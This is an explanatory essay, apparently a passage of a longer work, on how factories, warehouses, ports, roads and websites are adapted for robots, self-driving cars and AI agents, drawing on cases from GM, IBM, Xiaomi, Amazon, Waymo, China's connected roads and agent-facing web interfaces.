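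The case study's figure of nearly $45 billion covers GM's spending on its whole car business from 1980 to 1986. Most of the money went on automating factories, but some paid for new models. GM planned to spend another $34.7 billion by 1989. Its finance chief, F. Alan Smith, pointed out that the company could have bought both Toyota and Nissan for that amount.

Robert Lutz, a former senior executive at several American carmakers, blamed the high cost of heavily automated plants, which owners must run at full speed all the time to earn a return, and their lack of flexibility to make something else when demand changes. GM also replaced assembly workers with technicians who cost much more. According to Assembly Magazine's *Working with the lights out*, big plants belonging to most of the major car suppliers ended up as little more than warehouses for obsolete equipment. People could adjust to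 slightly modified parts that robots could not handle.

Phil Benton, a former president of Ford, thought GM had done things in the wrong order, because a company has to make its production consistent before it automates. This fits the engineers' advice about fixed positions and predictable parts. GM seems to have installed robots before the rest of the factory was ready for them.

The most telling comparison is with NUMMI, a joint venture in which GM and Toyota reopened an old GM plant in Fremont, California, under Toyota's managers. They simplified job classifications, organised workers into teams and gave them more power to stop the line when they saw a problem, rather than filling the plant with robots. *Failure Reasons*, from the same University of Texas project, reports that NUMMI became as productive as GM's high-tech factories. The comparison isn't exact, because NUMMI made small cars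 such as the Toyota Corolla, which may have been easier to build. Even so, it is good evidence that rebuilding for robots wasn't worthwhile in this case. It also shows that rivals didn't have to copy GM to compete with it. Toyota was also less automated than Nissan, and more successful.

### IBM's Proprinter

A product designed for robots to assemble can also be easy for people to assemble. In the 1980s IBM developed the Proprinter, a desktop printer for its personal computers, with few parts so that an automated line could assemble it easily. *Matrix printer* (Newman and Krakinowski, 1987) describes a machine without the usual screws, pulleys, belts and brackets, whose parts snap together.

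Westinghouse, another American manufacturer, used the printer in a training film for its engineers, in which a man assembles one in a few minutes with his bare hands. Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular design for assembly 1980s style* (2021) points out that his hands don't have to be especially nimble, because nearly all the movements go straight down and gravity helps. A plastic screw drives the print head, so he has no belt to thread. These features would also help a one-handed robot.

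The film makes the job look somewhat easier than it was. One reader of the Hackaday article noticed that many of the "parts" were preassembled, and the few minutes don't include that work. Another reader, who said he had designed the screw, recalled that IBM's rule was "no pulleys, no screws, no springs." He also said that IBM wanted to make the printer in the United States when many companies were moving production to Singapore. If so, the redesign may have kept some assembly work in the country while reducing the work each printer required.

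Engineers had already begun to treat easy assembly as a goal in its own right. *Design for Assembly in Action* (1987) compared the Proprinter with the Epson MX80, the most popular Japanese printer of its type, to demonstrate a method for making products easier to assemble. The method covered assembly by hand, by high-speed machinery and by general-purpose robots.

If a person can assemble a Proprinter in a few minutes, a robot would save less labour, and the factory's owner may have less reason to buy one. But a simpler design can also shift work from people to robots. In one keyboard redesign, engineers cut the number of kinds of part from 370 to 11 and eliminated all 65 screws. Workers had assembled the old keyboard by hand, but robots assembled almost all of the new one.

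Easy assembly also didn't guarantee easy repair. A former repair technician remembered the Proprinter as simple to fix, but another reader recalled that the plastic holding his school's printers together became brittle and broke. A case that opens easily doesn't help a robot that only assembles printers, so designers have to consider the repairer separately.

### Humanoid robots in Xiaomi's car plant

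Humanoid robots could avoid some of the rebuilding, because a robot with roughly the shape and reach of a person might be able to work at a station designed for people. Xiaomi began testing this in 2026 at its Beijing car plant, which already had more than 700 robots and produced a car every 76 seconds (Xinhua, 2025).

In Xiaomi's first trial, which the company called an "internship", two humanoid robots worked for three hours and completed about 90% of their tasks, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026). They worked mainly at a station for installing self-tapping nuts, which cut their own thread as they go on. eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* gives a 90.2% success rate for that station and a cycle time of 76 seconds, to match the pace of the line.

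By July the rate had risen to 98%, which Xiaomi said was one percentage point below the rate for human workers. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) also reports two new tasks, sorting side panels for the centre console and folding parts bins for reuse, each with a success rate of 90%. The panels are flexible, and Sprovieri's engineers would rather keep flexible parts away from robots.

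The robot at the nut station has improved a lot, but it still fails about twice as often as a person. About 142 cycles of 76 seconds fit into three hours. If each cycle counts as one attempt, a robot that succeeds 90.2% of the time fails about 14 times in that period. At 98% it fails about three times, and a person at 99% fails once or twice.

If humanoids become reliable enough, owners could automate some jobs without redesigning the parts or the workstation. Xiaomi's results don't yet show that a humanoid can replace a worker, even at the nut station. Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that the company published the July figure without the cycle time, the number of parts handled, or the robot's uptime. Xiaomi also didn't disclose how much the robot did on its own, so people may have helped it.

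## Amazon's warehouses and automated container ports

Amazon has closed large parts of its warehouses to people and filled them with robots, but people still work in the rest. It has more than a million robots and still employs more than 1.5 million people, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). People and robots often handle the same order, so these warehouses show more clearly than Changping how rebuilding for robots affects the workers who stay. Automated container ports use a similar design for much heavier goods.

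### From Kiva to Shreveport

Before Amazon had robots, workers called pickers walked 10 to 20 miles a day along aisles of shelves to collect orders, according to *Inside Amazon’s massive robot rollout* (Del Rey, 2024). Amazon bought Kiva Systems in 2012, for $775 million according to *Amazon Now Employs Nearly as Many Robots as People in Its Warehouses* (Shibu, 2025). Kiva's robots, which are low machines on wheels, removed most of the walking by driving under a set of shelves, lifting it and carrying it to a picker's workstation.

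Amazon's robots only had to lift shelves, while a person still worked out how to take hold of a book or a bottle of shampoo. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, points out that this meant Amazon didn't have to solve the harder problem of grasping items.

The robots needed a specially prepared floor. According to Amazon, Hercules, a later model, finds its way by reading a grid of coded markers on the floor, and only authorised specialists may enter the area where it drives. Amazon's engineers made Hercules about 20 cm high, 10 cm lower than its predecessor, which left more room for stock above it. The shelves suit pickers less well, because they have to climb a ladder to reach the highest compartments, about 2.4 metres up.

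Amazon then added robotic arms, starting with Robin, which uses suction cups to lift packages one at a time from a pile. At a warehouse near Nashville, Del Rey saw Robin arms behind a fence placing each package on a small mobile robot, which carried it towards the exit docks.

Amazon opened the first of its 12th-generation warehouses in Shreveport, Louisiana, in October 2024. It has five floors and more than 3 million square feet. Amazon says it was the first site with new technology in every main stage of the work. It combines eight robot systems that the company had mostly developed separately.

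Amazon also says it designed these systems to fit into its existing buildings, which could let them spread faster than unit drive did in factories. Its warehouse in Wilmington, Delaware, which opened in 2021, already had about 6,000 robots when Amazon began adding more, according to WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots*. Robots there sort about 80% of packages. Amazon has kept some manual sorting stations, which it opens in busy seasons when the robotic arms can't keep up.

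### One order's route through Shreveport

Amazon's Sequoia is a multilevel storage system that can hold more than 30 million items in containers. Mobile robots bring the containers to employees, who take out the ordered items. The workstations present goods between mid-thigh and mid-chest height, so employees don't have to squat or reach overhead. Other goods arrive on shelves carried by Hercules robots or by Titan robots, which can lift twice as much.

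Sparrow, a robotic arm with cameras, can pick out single items and gather them in a container for an order. Amazon says Sparrow can handle more than 200 million different products. The container then goes to employees before packing. One machine measures the order and makes a paper bag to fit it.

From here on, robots do most of the handling. Robin, a robotic arm, moves the package from a conveyor belt to a mobile robot and sets damaged packages aside. Another arm, Cardinal, picks the package out of a pile, reads the label and places it in a cart bound for a particular truck. Proteus, a wheeled robot, takes the cart to the loading dock.

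People therefore touch the soap mainly near the start, when they store and pick it. At Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, they also load the trailers, because somebody has to arrange packages of different sizes to use the space well, according to Realtid's *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*. Workers there also deal with damaged and mislabelled goods.

Karen Weise, a New York Times reporter, described her visit to Shreveport in an interview carried by WFAE, *Amazon wants to use robots to avoid adding over 500,000 new jobs* (2025). She said large areas had almost nobody in them, while others still had a lot of people doing jobs that robots couldn't yet do efficiently or consistently.

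The closed areas are mostly for robots that can't safely share a floor with people. Proteus can, because its sensors detect obstacles and it doesn't depend on markers. Workers said they weren't confident that an approaching free-moving robot had detected them, so Amazon gave these robots eyes that appear to look up at whoever is nearby. Engineers are also testing a version of Proteus that takes instructions in ordinary language, and Amazon expects to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027, according to FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*. Proteus doesn't need the special floor or closed area that Hercules does, which is some evidence that more capable robots need less rebuilding than Floridi expected stupid ones to need.

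### Why people still pick

Only a few thousand of Amazon's million robots are arms that can pick up goods or packages. The company expects to more than double the number of these arms in 2026, but the record of Vulcan, its first arm with a sense of touch, shows why Amazon still needs human pickers.

Vulcan picks items from the top and bottom compartments of the shelves so that people don't have to climb ladders or crouch. BTW Media's *Amazon Robotics at one million machines* reports that Amazon assigned Vulcan 6,561 items in one trial. For about a fifth of them, the software couldn't find a workable plan and passed the job to a person. Vulcan tried to pick 5,157 items and succeeded with 4,690, which is 90.9% of its attempts but only 71.5% of the items assigned.

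Vulcan fails in nine of every 100 attempts, which would be unacceptable on an assembly line. Amazon can tolerate this only because a person can take over. Even then, a failed pick can mean another trip for the whole set of shelves and more traffic on the robots' floor. Amazon doesn't plan to expand Vulcan's use until 2027.

Amazon also introduced Blue Jay, a system of several arms working together, in October 2025 and had stopped using it by February 2026, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025). The company reportedly found Blue Jay expensive to make and hard to install, partly because it hung from the ceiling (Thubron, *Amazon's latest round of layoffs hits its robotics unit*). Amazon said it would reuse the technology, but the cost of altering a building counted against the robot, even for a company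 that can spread development costs over hundreds of sites.

Amazon may nevertheless go further at its delivery stations, where workers sort packages for delivery vans. Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Climbs As Amazon Reportedly Plans Automation Initiative* describes a leaked plan for "fully automated" stations, beginning with a $103 million pilot in 2028. The stations would process packages at about 2.5 times the present rate. Amazon called the project an early-stage concept and disputed the plan's costs and dates.

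### Two accounts of jobs

Amazon presented Shreveport as good for employment. It said the site would employ 2,500 people once fully running, and that sites like it would need 30% more staff in maintenance, reliability and engineering. It also said these sites processed orders up to 25% faster.

In October 2025 the New York Times published a different account, based on interviews and internal documents, which Gizmodo summarises in *Leaked Amazon Plans Say Robots Will Help It Avoid Hiring 600,000 Workers*. Robots let Amazon run Shreveport with about 25% fewer workers than it would have needed without them, and the company planned to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027. Its automation team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by then, and aimed to automate 75% of operations in the long term. Executives had also told the board that Amazon might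 be able to double its sales by 2033 without adding American staff, which would avoid more than 600,000 hires.

Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected one team's view, not the company's hiring strategy, and that it was about to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season. Its head of operations, Udit Madan, said the company had a record of using savings from automation to create new jobs, for example at delivery hubs in rural areas. Weise said that some of the documents were presentations to the board, which makes them harder to dismiss as one team's speculation.

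The two accounts of Shreveport are more consistent than they seem. Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon Robotics, expected sites of this kind to be 25% more productive. If he meant output per hour of work, the same number of orders would need 20% fewer hours, which is close to the 25% reduction in the documents. Both figures are also compatible with Amazon's 2,500 jobs, since that number covers the people it hires and the documents' figure covers the hires it avoids. If 2,500 is a quarter less than an older design would have needed, that design would have employed about 3,300 people.

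However, the planned copies don't account for all of the 160,000. If each of 40 sites avoided about 800 hires, the total would be around 33,000. Unless the other sites are much larger or save much more labour, most of the reduction would have to come from elsewhere, such as older buildings that Amazon refits.

Company-wide figures are hard to interpret. A Wall Street Journal analysis found that Amazon averaged 670 employees per site in 2024, the lowest in 16 years. But Del Rey (2025) notes in *Amazon’s layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question* that Amazon had opened many small delivery sites, which employ fewer people. The Journal also found that packages shipped per employee rose from 175 in 2015 to about 3,870. That 22-fold increase is too large to credit to robots alone, and part of it probably reflects Amazon delivering packages it used to hand to other carriers.

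Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, told Del Rey that a warehouse with 1,000 workers wouldn't have fewer in future. He argued that a site with more robots would process more orders, so people would have more errors to fix as well as more machines to maintain. Staffing at the Tracy warehouse seems to fit his argument, having risen from about 1,000 people when it opened in 2023 to more than 3,000 by October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026). But Amazon attributed the increase mainly to growing demand, and a new site may open before it has hired all its staff. A manager at Tracy estimated that one Robin arm does sorting that two to seven people used to do.

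So far, orders have grown enough for Amazon to keep hiring while using less labour per order. Whether that continues depends as much on demand as on robots. Nobody yet holds the jobs in the documents, so Amazon could carry out the plan without dismissing anyone. That makes the loss harder to see than that of the California tomato pickers.

### Injuries and the pace of work

Kiva's robots automated the walking part of the job, which let pickers pick more items an hour. Amazon then expected more picks per hour, and workers repeated the same movements more often. They also no longer had the walks between shelves, which had rested their arms and shoulders.

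The best evidence on injuries comes from a study in the journal ILR Review by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, who compared more than 150 warehouses using data from 2016 to 2019. Spider's Web's *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (2026) reports that severe injuries were 40% lower in warehouses with robots, but less severe injuries, mainly from strain and repetitive movement, were 77% higher. The researchers linked the increase partly to a faster pace.

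With these percentages, the total number of injuries would rise unless at least about two thirds of injuries were severe to begin with. A warehouse could therefore have fewer severe injuries, such as broken bones, even as more of its workers got hurt.

The researchers also read Reddit posts by Amazon warehouse workers. Workers in robotic warehouses described the work as easier on the body but more mentally draining, according to *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

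Reveal, an investigative news organisation, obtained company records for 2016 to 2019 and found that serious injuries were more common in Amazon warehouses with robots, according to the Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon's 'Safe' New Robot Won't Fix Its Worker Injury Problem*. This seems to contradict the ILR Review study, which covers the same years, but the two may have defined serious injuries differently. A strain that keeps a worker off normal duties, for example, might count as serious in one and not in the other. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, also found higher injury rates at robotic sites in data Amazon filed with the US government for 2017 to 2020.

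More recent figures conflict too. For 2023, Amazon reported 8.5% fewer injuries at sites with robots than at those without. Senator Bernie Sanders, who led a Senate investigation of the company, cited internal data showing a rate 28% higher at sites with robots. Amazon rejected the investigation's conclusions and said its overall rate of recordable injuries had improved by 30% in four years. Neither comparison shows what the robots caused, because robotic warehouses may also differ from the others in size, the goods they handle or how busy they are. The ILR Review study deserves more weight because it separates kinds of injury and was done by researchers with no obvious stake in the result, but its data end before Amazon introduced Sequoia, Sparrow or Vulcan. Sequoia's better working height should reduce reaching and bending, but it won't reduce repetition if pickers have to work faster.

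The evidence on pace is more consistent. Nearly 1,000 Amazon workers answered the union coalition's 2021 online survey and said that robots had sped up the work and forced them into quick, repetitive movements. People with complaints are more likely to answer such a survey, but Del Rey's reporting on pick rates supports their account. Greenwood, who co-wrote the study, argues that earlier automation mostly took over dangerous work and did it at a distance from people. He says in Capital's *Amazon a depășit un milion de roboți în depozite* that the robots in Amazon's warehouses work close to people and can set the pace.

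Amazon is also using software that compares workloads across a warehouse and recommends moving staff between tasks, recalculating about every three minutes, according to Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*. Internal estimates put the saving at nearly 7 million hours of labour a year. Much of this is time when workers stand at a station with nothing to do, though some of it was probably also rest. Amazon says the system helps managers and won't replace them.

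### Automated container ports

In an automated container terminal, cranes on rails stack containers in a yard that people don't normally enter. Driverless vehicles may carry the containers between the yard and the cranes that load and unload the ship. Staff in a control room watch through cameras and take over a crane when the software can't complete a move. One person can look after several cranes, because at any given moment most of them don't need help.

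Ports had a large advantage over warehouses even before automation, because shipping containers come in a few standard sizes with the same corner fittings, so a crane can grip almost any of them in the same way. Sparrow has to handle 200 million products because Amazon can't ask every manufacturer to use identical boxes. But standard containers also made work much faster for human crane drivers, so they didn't by themselves favour machines over people. Closing the yard to people does favour machines, because the port can't go back to using drivers without changing the layout again.

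A closed yard also has drawbacks. When a machine breaks down, staff have to stop the equipment around it before a technician can safely go in. Wilmington can open its manual sorting stations when the robots reach their limit, but a yard with no room for people can't fall back on manual work. Saving labour in the yard also may not get a ship away sooner if the quay cranes are holding it up.

Dockworkers' unions have long bargained over automation, so a port operator may need their agreement before it can rebuild. Amazon's warehouse workers have less bargaining power. Greenwood thinks that workers lose some control over how they do their jobs when automated systems set the pace, and that this can also weaken their collective bargaining. If he is right, workers have the best chance of influencing a redesign before the robots are installed.

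## Roads and self-driving cars

One way to make a car drive itself is to give it sensors and software that can cope with existing roads. Another is to alter the road so that a simpler car can manage. In 1997 eight cars drove themselves down a San Diego freeway in a lane studded with magnetic markers, according to American Scientist's *Leave the Driving to It*. Later cars did without the markers. Some drove through city traffic in contests sponsored by the US military, and Google ran seven cars over 140,000 miles of public road with a person on board who seldom intervened. Google's project became Waymo, now owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

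The lane with magnets resembles the marked floor of an Amazon warehouse, except that Amazon can close its floor to people. Roads are shared, as city streets were when carmakers and motorists redefined them as places for cars in the 1920s.

### The virtual railroad

The engineer Robert Marks uses the term "virtual railroad" for a road that people have simplified until a car can follow it almost as a train follows a track. His colleague William Dembski based a warning on the idea in *Virtual Railroads and West Virginia Back Roads*, an essay published on the website Mind Matters in 2018.

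Dembski argued that ordinary roads produce an indefinitely long list of odd situations, which people handle easily but machines need special training for. A car that hands control to a person at difficult moments wouldn't solve the problem, because it isn't fully automated. He expected engineers to follow the mathematician George Pólya's advice to find an easier problem when you can't solve the one you have. With political approval, they would build roads with uniform lanes, predictable access and electronic sensors. Cars could then drive themselves without anything like a human driver's ability.

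Dembski feared that governments would ban people from driving on the rebuilt roads. The back roads of West Virginia might even close to everyone, if people were no longer trusted to drive and machines still couldn't drive there. He thought self-driving cars would be a real advance for AI if they succeeded on roads as people use them, but he objected to making the task easier and then claiming the same success.

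Bartlett (2019), writing for the same website, also doubted that AI alone could solve the problem, but he wanted the virtual railroad. He proposed special lanes that would expand and join up until people could make long trips in a truly self-driving car.

### Waymo on ordinary streets

Waymo runs driverless taxis on streets shared with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. It served six American metropolitan areas in February 2026 and 15 cities by the end of October, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* puts the fleet at about 4,000 cars and the service at more than half a million paid rides a week in September. That is well short of Waymo's target of a million a week by the end of 2026. Waymo was already providing 500,000 a week in May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends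 all freeway rides over safety* (2026).

By the end of June, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five cities without a driver. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that means about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020. There were also 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

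These are Waymo's own figures, although the research behind them has passed peer review, according to Quartz (2026). Quartz also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo compares them with human crash rates on surface streets, excluding freeways. The record is therefore strong evidence that the cars are safer than people on the kinds of street Waymo has chosen, but much weaker evidence about other roads.

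Self-driving cars had trouble with Dembski's odd situations in 2026. In May, Waymo suspended freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami because its cars needed to handle construction zones better. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) reports one passenger's account of a car speeding through cones and past construction trucks. Waymo later recalled thousands of cars because some had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

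Waymo issued a separate recall of 3,791 cars over flooding. On faster roads, a car could detect standing water and slow down but fail to stop. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that, as a temporary fix, Waymo widened the range of conditions in which its cars wouldn't drive. Waymo also suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas during extreme weather.

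None of this required anyone to alter a road. Waymo kept its cars away from the difficult places while its engineers worked on the software, and freeway rides returned gradually from the end of July. But avoiding hard conditions, like rebuilding roads, is a way to make the problem easier, as Pólya advised.

### Maps, helpers and pick-up zones

Waymo also prepares each city in less visible ways before it offers rides. People first drive its cars to map the streets, and specialists then sit behind the wheel during tests. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes the same preparations for Waymo's first German city.

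Like magnets in a lane, a map gives the car information about the street, so the car doesn't have to discover everything as it drives. Unlike magnets, it leaves the street unchanged for everyone else. Waymo can reuse its map in the next car it buys, but a rival entering the city will probably have to make its own. Someone also has to update the map when the street changes.

Remote staff help when a car's software is uncertain what to do. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that they answer queries from the car but don't drive it, and that the software can accept or reject their advice. In February 2026 about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or roughly one for every 43 cars. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that some staff could make a stopped car creep forward at two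 miles an hour, but had never done this on an ordinary trip.

Cars need this help fairly often. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California from July to September. That is about one every 200 miles, or four per 100 rides, and the rate per mile had not changed from the previous quarter. The total doesn't show how many of the problems were serious. After questioning seven companies about their remote staff, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of a "stunning lack of transparency" and widely varying safety practices. By Dembski's strict standard, a car that needs a person at crucial moments still isn't fully automated, even if one person can help dozens of cars.

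Some physical infrastructure has also been built for self-driving cars. Waymo needs depots to charge and maintain its cars, and its passengers have their own signposted pick-up and drop-off area at a stadium in Las Vegas, according to Waymo. The company also needs permission to operate, and in August 2026 California's Public Utilities Commission approved an expansion that brought its permitted area to 18 counties. Such permission changes who may offer rides but doesn't require other people to use the street differently.

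People may change their behaviour anyway. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that pedestrians and drivers in cities often respond to each other socially. On a dark country road, where he couldn't tell whether a driver had seen him, he would get out of the way, into the bushes if necessary. Pedestrians who can't read a driverless car's intentions might do the same in town. Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries doesn't rule this out, because people keeping out of its cars' way would also lower the rate.

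### China's connected roads

China's government has put much more effort into equipping roads. In July 2024 it chose 20 cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Chongqing, to test what it calls vehicle-road-cloud integration. Roadside cameras and radar watch the traffic, computers process the data, and radio links pass information to suitably equipped cars. A car could, for example, receive information about a traffic signal without having to see it. A cloud computing system coordinates traffic across a wider area. The government wanted a shared national standard by 2026, according to Shenzhen Daily's *SZ to pilot 'vehicle-road-cloud integration' for smart cars* (2024).

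Proposed investment in China's road connectivity plans exceeded 600 billion yuan (about $84 billion), including 404.7 billion for city roads and 132.7 billion for highways (Caixin Global, 2024). Caixin Global's *How the Wheels Could Fall Off China's Road Connectivity Plan* cites an industry employee's estimate that equipping a single intersection could cost as much as 500,000 yuan. Nanjing planned to upgrade 3,700 intersections by 2026 (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2024), which would cost up to 1.85 billion yuan at that price. For the longer term, Yicai Global's *China Is Working on Vehicle-Road-Cloud Integration Plan Likely to Cost USD376 Billion* reports an industry estimate of 2.7 trillion yuan and a goal of equipping more than 5.4 million kilometres of road.

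The results so far are modest. The analyst firm TechInsights, in *China C-V2X* (2026), counts more than 11,000 roadside units and 20 cities with full coverage, but only about 4% of vehicles had the necessary equipment in 2025, and fewer than 30 mass-produced models offered it. The firm expects the share to reach about 25% by 2030, but only if the government introduces mandates.

Coverage may also be sparser than it sounds. If 11,000 units were divided equally among the 20 cities, each would have about 550, far fewer than the number of intersections Nanjing planned to upgrade. At 500,000 yuan each, 11,000 units would cost 5.5 billion yuan, less than 1% of the proposed investment. That figure excludes cloud systems and other equipment, but it suggests that much of the planned roadside work had yet to be done.

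Chinese carmakers were waiting to see whether the system would be worthwhile, and high initial costs deterred many of them, according to All About Industries' *From the Vehicle to the Cloud*. They have good reason to wait, because their customers will also drive where there is no roadside equipment. The cars therefore have to work without it, and once they can, carmakers gain less from paying for a connection. Cities get little benefit from their equipment until enough cars can use it. A mandate could break this deadlock, but it wouldn't by itself show that the cars needed the equipment.

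Supporters think connecting cars to each other and to the road will matter more as cars improve. One argues in China Daily that a car without intelligence has no need to interact with its surroundings, whereas a capable one can make more use of information from other cars and the road. This is plausible, since a camera on a pole can see round a corner that a car's own sensors can't. If he is right, better cars might benefit more from the equipment even if they need it less.

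In January 2026 the Internet Info Agency (2026) reported a draft standard for roadside equipment in the pilot cities and described the technology as a "digital track". This is very close to Marks's phrase, but the agency meant it as praise. The equipment gives extra information to some cars, but everyone, including human drivers, still uses the same streets.

### Michigan's automated lane

An American project comes closer to what Dembski feared. The Michigan Department of Transportation and Cavnue, a company that builds roads with digital equipment, plan to convert one existing lane in each direction for connected and automated vehicles along about 39 miles of Interstate 94 between Ann Arbor and Detroit. The department's *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor Project* describes better pavement, new lane striping and poles with cameras, radar and radio equipment. Flexible posts would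 probably separate the lane from the rest of the road, with gaps for vehicles to enter and leave. The department says ordinary roads are complex and unpredictable, and that the lane would "simplify operations for vehicles".

At first, cars with ordinary drivers could use the lane too. The department might reserve it for connected and automated vehicles once enough of them were using it, but hasn't set the threshold. A 2021 state law allows the department to designate roadways for automated vehicles and charge a fee, although collecting one on an interstate would need federal approval. The department expects private money to pay for construction.

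Smoother pavement and clear striping also make driving easier for people, and cameras that spot a crash quickly could bring help sooner. But if the lane became automated-only, other drivers would lose part of a public road they already use. They would still have the remaining lanes, so the restriction would be much milder than the ban Dembski imagined.

The lane has also had little to do with driverless cars so far. A three-mile pilot began in spring 2024 to work with driver-assistance features such as adaptive cruise control, according to Michigan Public (2024), and the people in those cars still had to drive. The project passed its federal environmental review in April 2025, and the pilot was due to end that December, but Michigan has yet to show that the equipment makes automated driving safer or cheaper. Truck News' *Tennessee moves forward with Smart Freight pilot program* reports that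 Tennessee has since chosen Cavnue to equip part of Interstate 40 near Memphis for a freight trial that should run through 2028.

### Does a better car need less rebuilding?

Waymo has the most capable cars of the three projects and has altered the roads least. Most of its preparation goes into maps, software and staff. Like the example of Amazon's Proteus robot, this suggests that more capable machines may require less rebuilding of infrastructure.

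The comparison doesn't prove it, because the projects differ in much more than the ability of the cars. Waymo doesn't own the streets and couldn't have rebuilt them on its own, so it had to make a car that could use them as they were. A better test would be to run the same car on similar roads with and without roadside equipment. China's low take-up is also ambiguous, because carmakers might ignore even useful equipment until they could rely on finding it everywhere.

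Waymo's streets had already been rebuilt for human motorists. American cities spent a century adding lane lines, signals and crosswalks, and robotaxis benefit from all of them. A street from 1910 would probably have been much harder for a robotaxi to navigate.

Cost could still be a reason to adapt roads to self-driving cars. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion from July to September 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Alphabet doesn't report Waymo's share separately, and a company expanding as quickly as Waymo would probably lose money anyway. But a car that can handle ordinary streets could still cost more to run than a simpler car on a prepared lane. If so, freight companies that use the same highway every day would have more reason to pay for such a lane than a taxi company whose passengers might want to go anywhere in the city.

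## Websites and online services built for AI agents

A website's owner can add a separate interface for AI agents without changing the existing pages, whereas rebuilding a road for machines changes it for everyone who drives there. The interface lists the actions the site offers and the information each one needs, so an agent can call an action directly without finding the right button.

### One purchase, two routes

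Suppose someone asks an agent to buy two bags of coffee from an online shop. If the shop has only ordinary pages, the agent first has to work out what is on the screen. It can take a screenshot, read the page's code, or do both. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) explains that a screenshot misses anything the page hides, such as the options in a closed drop-down menu. The code leaves nothing out, but much of it only controls how the page looks.

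The agent then guesses which box is for searching, types "coffee" and looks at the page again. It opens a product, guesses which control sets the quantity and clicks what looks like the add-to-cart button. Some buttons appear only when a mouse pointer passes over them, as Journal du Net's *Comment ouvrir votre site aux agents IA avec WebMCP* points out. After each step the agent has to check what happened and try something else if a pop-up blocked the click or the cart contains only one bag.

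If the shop has an agent interface, the browser gives the agent a list of declared actions. Journal du Net gives the example of "add_to_cart", which requires a product identifier and a whole-number quantity of at least one. The agent calls a search action, finds the coffee's identifier in the results, and calls "add_to_cart" with that identifier and the number two. The shop's code then fills the cart and returns the result.

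An online shop may not need much new code to support AI agents. Shopify's *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* (2026) describes actions for searching the catalogue, changing the cart and going to checkout in the online shops Shopify hosts. The cart actions use the same functions as Shopify's apps, and all the actions run in the shopper's open tab. Google (2026) says a site can also ask the user to confirm a sensitive action, such as a purchase.

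An agent buying coffee online still has to choose the right product. InfoQ (2026) reports that early adopters found agents also needed accurate information about policies, product rules and exceptions. For example, filling the cart correctly doesn't help if the shop doesn't deliver to the buyer's address.

### The case for agent interfaces

Lù and colleagues argue that researchers have put too much effort into teaching agents to use pages made for people, and should help design interfaces for agents instead. Their position paper deliberately offers no prototype.

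Lù and colleagues give cost as one reason for building websites for agents. The code of a page can exceed a million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. If an agent reads a million tokens at each of 20 steps, at $2 per million, the task costs $40. This is closer to a worst case than a typical one, because few pages are that long and developers often trim the code first. But Lù and colleagues say that trimming methods tend not to work well on new websites.

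Ordinary pages also change in ways that affect agents more than people. If a company rewrites its site with newer tools but keeps its appearance, customers notice nothing, but an agent that reads the code finds a different page. Agents add to the load on a site's servers, and owners respond with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep bots out. As agents get better at solving these puzzles, the puzzles get harder for people too.

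Many sites already have application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software request data or actions. Lù and colleagues think APIs are poorly suited to agents because they usually offer fewer actions than the web page does. They also tend not to keep track of what the agent is viewing, so an agent that has a list of shoes may be unable to have the site sort it by price. An agent with a powerful access key might also bypass password prompts and other checks that would have stopped it on the page.

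The paper proposes six principles for agent interfaces:

- They should follow a common standard.
- They should serve people, who must be able to pause an agent or change its task.
- They should protect users and websites from malicious agents, malicious content and serious mistakes.
- They should give agents the information they need and leave out the rest.
- They should not add to a website's total computing load.
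- They should be easy for developers to build and maintain.

Some of the suggestions that follow would protect human visitors directly. For example, a site could make agents wait in a queue so they don't slow it down for everyone else.

Floridi thought people enveloped machines because the machines were stupid. Lù and colleagues make a different argument, because their agents can often use an ordinary page, but slowly, expensively and unreliably. More capable agents would weaken the argument about reliability but not necessarily the one about cost, since even a very capable agent has to process the page before using it.

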